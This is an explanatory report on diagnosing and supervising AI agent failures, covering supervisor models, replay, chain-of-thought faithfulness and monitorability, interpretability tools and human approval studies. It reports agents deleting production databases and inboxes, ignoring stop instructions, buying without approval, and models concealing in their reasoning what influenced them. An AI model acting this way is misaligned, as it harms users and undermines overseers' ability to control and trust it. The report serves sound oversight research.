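| Model | Diagnosis after the run | Live, failing runs | Interventions in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 |

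GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest at supervising live ones. The gap of 14.5 points, with an interval from 5 to 23, is unlikely to be due to chance. The other three models tested in both roles had no significant gap, so the two abilities can differ, but this result doesn't show that they usually do.

The supervisors all intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so GPT-6.1 Sol rarely missed one. It tended to use its one intervention too early and too weakly. In 81% of cases, it made the agent read a document or record, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48% of cases. In 40% of the runs, GPT-6.1 Sol intervened before the step it named after seeing the whole log. It wrote about 1,000 tokens per decision, while the two leading supervisors wrote roughly 6,000 and 9,000.

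DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, did about as well as any other supervisor, which suggests that checking every irreversible action beforehand does not require the largest models. But the same model had produced 41 of the 62 failures when it acted as the agent without extended reasoning, and as supervisor it reasoned at its maximum setting. The agent may therefore have been able to avoid some of these mistakes itself if it had reasoned for longer.

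Unneeded interventions did almost no harm in the simulation, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. A supervisor that replaced a correct payment in a real company could do more damage. The successful runs in the test were also unusually reliable, succeeding in at least 80% of replays. The test therefore omits the doubtful runs, where a human or automated supervisor would find it hardest to decide whether to intervene.

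The evidence from both tracks is narrow because the agents were small models working in one simulated company, and nearly all the failures came from two kinds of task. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, 210 attempts produced three systematic failures, and all three usually succeeded on replay. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about intermittent failures, which may be the main kind in better agents. It also measures whether a repair works, and a working repair need not identify the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a model can score equally well by making it read the policy or by correcting the payment. Either repair is enough for an operator who wants to save the run, but preventing the next such failure may depend on finding step 5.

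### What replay requires

A simulated shop is easy to restore. A working company's agent needs four things for the same experiment, and deployed systems often lack at least one:

- **The exact inputs.** Public reports of deleted databases omit what the model received, as do the logs in Who&When.
- **The tool results.** A replay must return the recorded results up to the changed step. After that, live services may answer differently. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had accepted in the original run.
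- **The same model.** Providers update the models they host, and a customer usually cannot keep an old version. A company can store an open model and run it unchanged.
- **A restorable state.** Backups can restore files and databases, but they cannot recall an email or a payment.

Even a good backup can omit something that affects the rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the random number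 sequence that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. Comparing restored copies only with each other would miss such a fault.

The differences did not change the final result in that experiment. Liu and Lu (2026) also found many mismatches that looked harmless in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by executing the recorded code again. Under the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were in messages about when a login token would expire, and the databases usually ended up the same.

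Even when the database records match, the state may differ. Liu and Lu restored a run in two ways and got identical database records. In one version, all the logins had produced the same token, so logging out also disabled the token that a later command needed, and the command failed. In the other, the tokens differed and the command worked. A live agent might also react to a changed message that recorded code ignores.

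Timing is a further problem with agents that work through a screen. Bang and colleagues sometimes had to repeat a replay up to three times because the programs on the screen got out of sync with the recorded actions.

When the agent can't be rerun, an investigator can ask a model to judge hypothetical corrections. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, traces the error back through the log and has a model assess which correction would resolve it. Its results matched the labels in Who&When more often than those of earlier methods did. But nobody runs the agent with the correction, so the method has no check against one that seems plausible but would fail, like the larger refund at step 42.

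A simpler experiment needs only the stored input and the same model version. The engineer has the model generate that one output many times and reads the results without executing any of them. At PocketOS, this could have shown how often the model wrote the delete command in that situation, but not whether an agent that wrote something else would have finished the task safely.

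## Whether the model can explain its own output

Running the model many times on the stored input shows how often it produces a given output. To find out why, an engineer can change one thing in the input and count again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure in *Would this change your answer?* and applied it to thousands of unexpected outputs. In one case, a user had asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds its second. With the arguments 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the arguments `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, which showed that Gemma had relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

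In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call when the developer's standing instructions required a reply with "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Someone reading the log would probably have called this a fabrication, but the instruction had left the model no way to report the missing file.

Such explanations predict what will happen if the input changes, so anyone with the input and the model can check them. They do not describe how the model computed its answer, or what in its training made it sensitive to a name. One investigation costs about $1 to $2 in model use. An investigator who lacks the exact input or the same model version has to rely on other evidence, such as the reasoning the model wrote at the time.

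### What the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if the model acknowledges the hint in it in such cases.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models often failed to acknowledge hints that had influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open models from nine families and found the same problem, although the rate of acknowledgement varied by 50 percentage points between models. Types of hint also differed more in how often the reasoning acknowledged them than in how often they changed the answer. The reasoning may therefore rarely mention something that strongly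 influenced the output.

Chance can make the reasoning look less faithful than it is. Suppose 12 answers in 100 switch to the hinted option, but 4 of them would have switched on a rerun even without the hint. A model that acknowledged every hint that mattered would then score 8 out of 12, or 67%. *Lie to Me* also cites a finding by Zaman and Srivastava that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A program that searches the text for an explicit mention might not count such reasoning as faithful.

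A planted hint is an unusually easy influence to find because it is a single sentence that the researchers chose. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. When Karvonen and colleagues applied their own procedure to reasoning models, they found many outputs whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

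The same wrong output can come with very different reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which a model should have followed a source document but might override it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the override. A Claude Sonnet model argued in 65% of its responses that the source was misinformation, then departed from it. The paper treats Claude's behaviour as the greater danger because the reasoning looks responsible to anyone who hasn't seen the original instruction. A reader who has seen it, however, learns more from Claude's reasoning than from GPT-4o's, because Claude's includes the objection to the source. These models are now old, and the researchers had to prompt them to reason in writing.

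Written reasoning is still worth keeping. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the reasoning can detect misbehaviour far better than monitors that see only actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning tends to be more informative. These findings support using the reasoning to detect problems more than using it to explain a particular bad command, because a reader can often spot a problem in text that omits the cause.

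Companies that run agents may not have the model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked suppliers' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the full text. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary written by a model, but some of its newest models left the reasoning out by default. An investigator who has only a summary cannot tell whether a cause missing from it was also missing from the reasoning.

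### Reasoning without words

A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent calculations it can do before writing the next token. To do a longer chain, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses this limit to distinguish systems that can do little sequential reasoning without writing it down from those that can do a lot. On a task that needs many sequential steps, the first kind must reason through the text. Any reasoning the second kind writes down is partly a learned tendency, which further training could remove.

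Many agent mistakes don't involve a long chain of reasoning. An agent can misread a price list in one short lookup, taking £60 from the toaster's line instead of £40 from the kettle's, and even an older model could do such a lookup without writing anything about it. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a bad plan than a misreading like this.

The set of tasks that models can do without writing is also growing. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives the *n* actual tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

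perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable, and the loss of visible reasoning is a side effect. Some changes to the architecture also reduced visible reasoning. The researchers call a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps an imperfect proxy for how hard the model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

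draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. The post also points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Looping would let it do more sequential work without text.

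Training can push in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. Their measure is mutual information, which for reasoning *R* and output *Y* is

*I*(*R*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output and *H*(*Y* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If an agent is equally likely to refund £40 or £60, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that always reveals the amount removes the whole bit, and reasoning that reads the same in both cases removes none. The method made reasoning more useful to monitors in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it also helped with models they had not degraded.

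A model's statement can predict its output without explaining it. For example, "I will refund £60" removes all uncertainty about the output but omits that the model misread the order. The prediction is enough for a supervisor to stop the payment, but an engineer needs to know the cause to prevent the next mistake.

### An agent's account of its own mistake

When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database, the harness adds the question to the history and the model generates a reply from that text. The reply is a new output, sampled in the same way as the delete command. The agents at Replit and PocketOS produced their apologies this way. Any capable model, including one that had never touched the database, could write a convincing first-person confession from the same log.

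The original model might still have an advantage. When it rereads its own words with the same history, it computes the same internal values for them, apart from small rounding differences. Those values could contain information about the cause that the log lacks. The advantage shrinks if the harness has condensed the history, and disappears if another model writes the reply. Chance may also be part of the cause. If the model gave the delete command a probability of 10%, a full explanation would include the fact that an unlikely command was selected by chance, but an ordinary log does not record that probability.

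Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models have such an advantage. They showed a model its own conversation and asked whether a particular change to the input, such as renaming the arguments in the animation script, would have changed what it did. They knew the correct answers because they had made each change and generated new responses. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same questions about the other. If a model had access to private information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model could, but the other model did just as well.

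This evidence comes from two small models, and earlier studies with planted hints disagree about whether such private access exists. Training made Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B far better at these questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation, but did not clearly surpass it.

Free explanations, which are closer to what a user gets from an agent, improved less. After training, the larger model was right 68% of the time about whether a hint had determined its answer, up from 59%, and the smaller one did not improve. For other behaviours, the researchers tested whether the trained models' explanations helped other models predict the effect of changes to the input. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were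 often wrong. An engineer who already understands the system may therefore do worse by trusting the agent's account.

Asking a model to explain its output can still be useful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that asking a model follow-up questions gave monitors additional information. Even if the model's explanation is not a memory of how it produced the output, it can contain a good clue, because the model may notice something in the log as a colleague reading it might.

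The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An engineer could test this explanation by adding a sentence to the stored input saying that the volume also holds production data, then counting how often the model still writes the delete command. A neutral sentence of similar length would serve as a control. If the delete commands became rare only with the informative sentence, the result would support the agent's explanation. If they stayed just as common, the mistaken guess was probably not the reason for the deletion.

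### Looking at the model's internal values

Probes for faulty steps reduce a model's internal values, called activations, to a score. Other tools are meant to translate the activations into words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features, each labelled with the concept it seems to represent. A natural-language autoencoder produces a free-form description of the activation, and an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about it.

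In one case published in 2026, a calculator returned a wrong result to a model, but the model gave the correct answer without mentioning the discrepancy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the natural-language autoencoder, used it to find an explanation. They found that the model had already computed the answer while reading the problem and relied on that result instead of the calculator's. The log contains only the problem, the wrong tool result and the right answer, so it could not show when the model computed that answer.

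Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical about how much the tool added. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in this case and the three others in the same paper from a description of the behaviour alone. A tool could still be useful if it showed which of several plausible guesses is right, so they also tested whether it did.

In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the probability that a given change to the input would alter the behaviour. A change counted as altering the behaviour if it shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not altering it if the shift was no more than 15. Opus could query one of the three tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model under study, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Some of the researchers had helped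 develop two of the three tools, which makes the negative result more credible.

The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the input and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For changes that did alter the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to hide something, such as a secret word. A hidden word stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the input. Finding "max" and "min" among Gemma's features therefore adds no information beyond what was in the script.

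The study does not cover methods that change a model's internal values, such as activation patching. An engineer could use patching to test a cause directly, by copying values from the response with `a` and `b` into the response with `max` and `min` and seeing which ones remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues excluded it because it comes close to running the experiment that the predictor had to forecast. They also suggest that activations alone may be insufficient, and that finding the connection may require studying the model's weights or circuits, the internal pathways that carry out a computation.

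#### From one output to a whole run

Even a perfect explanation of one output may be of little use in a long run. In the run where the agent renamed its account and then waited 81 turns for a reply, an analysis of the fiftieth waiting turn might correctly find that the model was relying on the statement that Alex Turner had the question. The engineer would then have to find where that statement came from and repeat the analysis there. Between the two points, the influence had passed through text, the chat system and the harness, all outside the model. The number of choices to explain also grows with the length of the run. If each of this run's 98 actions took 200 tokens to write, there would be 19,600 token choices to explain.

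Chaduvula and colleagues similarly argue that existing methods, including those that trace a model's circuits, explain behaviour at a single step, while users of agents want to know why the agent chose an action over the available alternatives, given its memory and earlier results. An explanation of a run therefore has to connect each choice to the tool calls and state that came before it.

In the paper's own results, a GPT-5 judge read the logs of whole runs on 50 airline tasks and checked for six kinds of problem. The clearest sign of failure was an agent losing track of the state of the task, for example by relying on an outdated constraint. The judge found this in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Incorrect tool use was more common in the successful runs, perhaps because those agents attempted more complex calls and recovered from minor errors. The percentages correspond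 to small numbers, 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, and the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Even so, the pattern found by reading whole runs can direct an engineer to the agent's record of the task.

### Faults below the model

Sometimes faulty output comes from a bug in the software that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such bugs, with overlapping effects, that worsened Claude's responses in August and September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August.

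| Bug | Visible effect | Models affected | Introduced | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse responses | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| Wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English responses, syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug could remove the most likely token | Changed from one request to the next | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25–26 August | 4–12 September |

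The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

An agent makes many requests, so even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many runs. If 0.8% of requests had been misrouted independently, 55% of runs with 100 requests would have included at least one. The errors were not independent, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. The problems therefore fell on fewer people, and some users had persistent problems while others had none.

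Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The decline would have been hard to detect when few requests were misrouted. If the model normally passes a test 80% of the time and every misrouted request fails, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the pass rate to 79.4%. By a rough calculation, an engineer would then need about 62,000 runs before the change and 62,000 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 180 runs before and 180 after would be enough. Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, so they often could not examine the responses that users complained about.

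The compiler bug is the most instructive for anyone tracing a bad action. Anthropic's software draws each token from only the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token was sometimes dropped, because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of precision and gave different results for which token was most likely. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools.

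Suppose an agent's model strongly favours a command that lists files, but the software drops that option and selects one that deletes them. In the log, the deletion would look like the agent's choice. Nothing in its earlier reasoning would explain it, and any reason the model gave in a later apology would be made up. Internal analysis is more useful here than for ordinary mistakes. If an engineer recomputes the probabilities from the stored input on a healthy server and finds that the chosen token was almost impossible, the fault is probably in the software or hardware that runs the model.

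That check requires the model's weights or a provider that reveals token probabilities, and most customers of hosted models have only the text. Even with full access, Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, and it removed the suspect code from that model as a precaution. It has since switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

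## Human approval steps: studies of people and products

An approval step makes an agent wait until a person accepts or rejects a plan or an action, so it can prevent damage that an explanation could only account for afterwards. The reviewer needs to know whether carrying out a command would be a mistake, but not how the model arrived at it. Experiments from 2026 indicate that reviewers miss many such mistakes, partly because agents ask for approval so often and partly because the requests omit relevant information.

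### Forms of approval

A user can approve the agent's plan before work starts. The harness can also pause for approval before every action, or only before irreversible ones, such as payments. Alternatively, the agent can work without asking while the user watches and interrupts if something looks wrong. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the type of oversight to the possible harm, with a log and a later check for routine navigation and a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions.

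Products often mix these forms. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an interface for web agents. Its users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a user either confirm an action or change its parameters first, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

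Every form of human oversight has gaps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later command. In the kettle refund, a careful reviewer would have accepted the plan, which was to look up the price, draft the refund, check it and pay. Someone watching the agent has to be paying attention at the right moment. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too fast. Interrupting the agent also comes too late when an action takes a single request, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

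### When the agent decides whether to ask

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagined a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. One remedy they suggested was for the company running the assistant to block any action that lacks explicit approval.

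OpenAI later released Operator, an agent that used websites through a browser and was meant to ask before placing an order. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find a cheap dozen eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed.

A coding agent's harness can hold every command for approval, because each one arrives as a tool call with a name and arguments. When an agent works through a screen, a purchase may be a mouse click like any other, so someone or something has to recognise that it spends money. If the model has to do this, the request for approval is itself a model output, and the model can fail to produce it.

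*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a similar failure with email. A safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. Like the code freeze at SaaStr, the approval step existed only as text in the model's input.

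### What users of Claude Code do

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention.

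A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Anthropic concedes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the requests a burden. Almost half of active command-line users had a rule letting some shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it examined. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

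In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

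Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but an automatically approved turn can contain more work, so more interruptions per turn need not mean closer supervision of each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Of all interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

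### Experiments with reviewers

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Approval fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but about 83% of testers who saw the command early also let it through. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, could affect people from the first request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this bias with an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. The testers also had little to lose because they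 were not working on their own projects, so someone guarding a company's only database might be less likely to approve the command.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the person for approval, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so cutting the number of requests from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter.

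A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked only 40% of the seven excessive actions. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

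Some people in this experiment may have approved actions because they wanted them, so the blocking rates may measure preferences as well as attention. In the group that saw every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Reviewing finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the basic checks did not reveal. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed it.

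A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the effect is real, it would be a problem for anyone supervising a reliable agent, because long stretches of correct work would separate the failures.

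In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, on four approval screens. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge an agent's answers using three kinds of summary. The table compares the experiments.

| Experiment | Harmful or wrong items | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | One request per session | 14% |
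| Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Yan, 34 people who approved every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 people per screen | 6 of 12 requests | 45% to 76% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people | 2 of every 3 answers | 39% to 65% |

Reviewers did worst by far where harmful items were rarest. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but people who often find reasons to reject requests are likely to keep reading them. Experiments in which half the requests are harmful therefore probably overstate how much an approval step would catch in ordinary use.

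### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day. One request is harmful and is equally likely to come at any point. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 each day and 5% after that, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment. The chance of catching the harmful one is

(50/200) × 17% + (150/200) × 5% = 8%

Now suppose the harness asks only about the ten actions each day that nobody could undo. The reviewer never reaches the tired stage, so they still catch 17% of the harmful actions they see. If a share *h* of all harmful actions are among the ten, the reviewer catches 17% × *h* of the total. This is better than asking about all 200 actions, which catches 8%, whenever *h* is above 8/17, or about 47%.

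| Requests per day | Share of harmful actions among them | Share caught | Caught in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 8% | 20 |
| 10 | 100% | 17% | about 43 |
| 10 | 50% | 8.5% | about 21 |
| 10 | 25% | 4.3% | about 11 |

The result depends on how well the harness recognises irreversible actions. A list of dangerous commands would include the deletion at PocketOS but might omit the Prisma command that wiped a live database, because its stated purpose was to compare two structures. Yan tested a model that used the names and descriptions of tools to sort them by their consequences. In a simulation, a rule against one type of action failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The test set was deliberately hard, and an *h* of 86% would still be well above the break-even point.

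Ten approval requests a day may be more than enough to cover irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, which would be one or two in 200. It based the estimate on about a million tool calls, which Claude classified one at a time without seeing the runs they belonged to.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires and reaches a similar conclusion, that safety is highest when the system sends the reviewer only some of its actions. Both calculations assume that fatigue depends on the number of requests, but people in Yan's experiment did no better with ten requests than with 18. Even at its best, the reviewer in the example misses 83% of harmful actions.

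The larger benefit of fewer requests may be more time for each one. At ten seconds each, 200 requests take 33 minutes a day. If there were only ten, the same 33 minutes would allow more than three minutes for each, long enough to open the order or look up which database a command will affect. Whether the reviewer uses that time well depends on what information the request includes.

### Early mistakes and late requests

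The fault often enters early, at a median of 18% of the way through Wang and colleagues' failed runs, while the harmful action may come near the end. Asking about every action does not solve this, because the faulty step may not need permission. Claude Code lets its agent read files and search text without approval, since neither changes anything. In the kettle run, the order agent made its mistake while reading an order. If the payment were the first action to need approval, the reviewer would see a request to send £60 to the right customer. A quick look at the order would seem to confirm the amount, because the toaster on it cost £60.

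Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. In their scenario, text planted by an attacker causes the copying, but an accidental error would lead to the same request.

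Asking for approval late in a task can still prevent the harm, but the work done since the mistake may be wasted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because one early error could otherwise force them to start again.

### What a request should show

For the kettle refund, a reviewer would need three pieces of information:

- **The effect:** £60 leaves the company's account, and the company cannot get it back.
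- **The target:** this customer, for the return of a kettle.
- **The assumption:** the kettle cost £60. The order lists the kettle at £40 and the toaster at £60.

The last line exposes the mistake. The effect and target alone would not, because nothing in them contradicts the amount.

Many approval requests show a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that such requests had contributed to 31 of its 290 reports. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

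Software should fill in the effect and target on an approval request from the system that will carry out the action, because a description written by the model may repeat the model's mistake. If the PocketOS agent had written an approval request, it might well have described the volume as part of staging.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better information helps, using four screens. The second and third screens each added information, and the fourth contained the same facts as the third. The fourth showed the user's original instruction, the exact action, and the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, with links to the evidence.

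| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| With the original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, rearranging them reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens. A single sentence about the combined effect may not be enough for the long chains typical of agents' failures.

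People are especially likely to miss an agent's assumptions. In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three studies, people asked an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between designs. The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions, and participants in the third study found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they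 were also more confident that the agent was right, so a clear list can reassure people about items they have not checked.

### When approving a plan helps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests for individual actions. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the rejected plans were not necessarily wrong. The difference in rejection rates suggests that people read plans more carefully than action requests, perhaps because they see fewer plans and can judge them against what they wanted.

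Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of supervising agents with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through plans, but people's success at intervening once a problematic action was visible did not improve as much.

A plan can reveal only some kinds of mistake. If an agent proposes to rename an account to find a colleague, the user can object before it changes the account. If it proposes to look up a price and then misreads the page, the user could not have caught the error from the plan. Plan approval is therefore most useful when the main uncertainty is what the user wants or which method to use.

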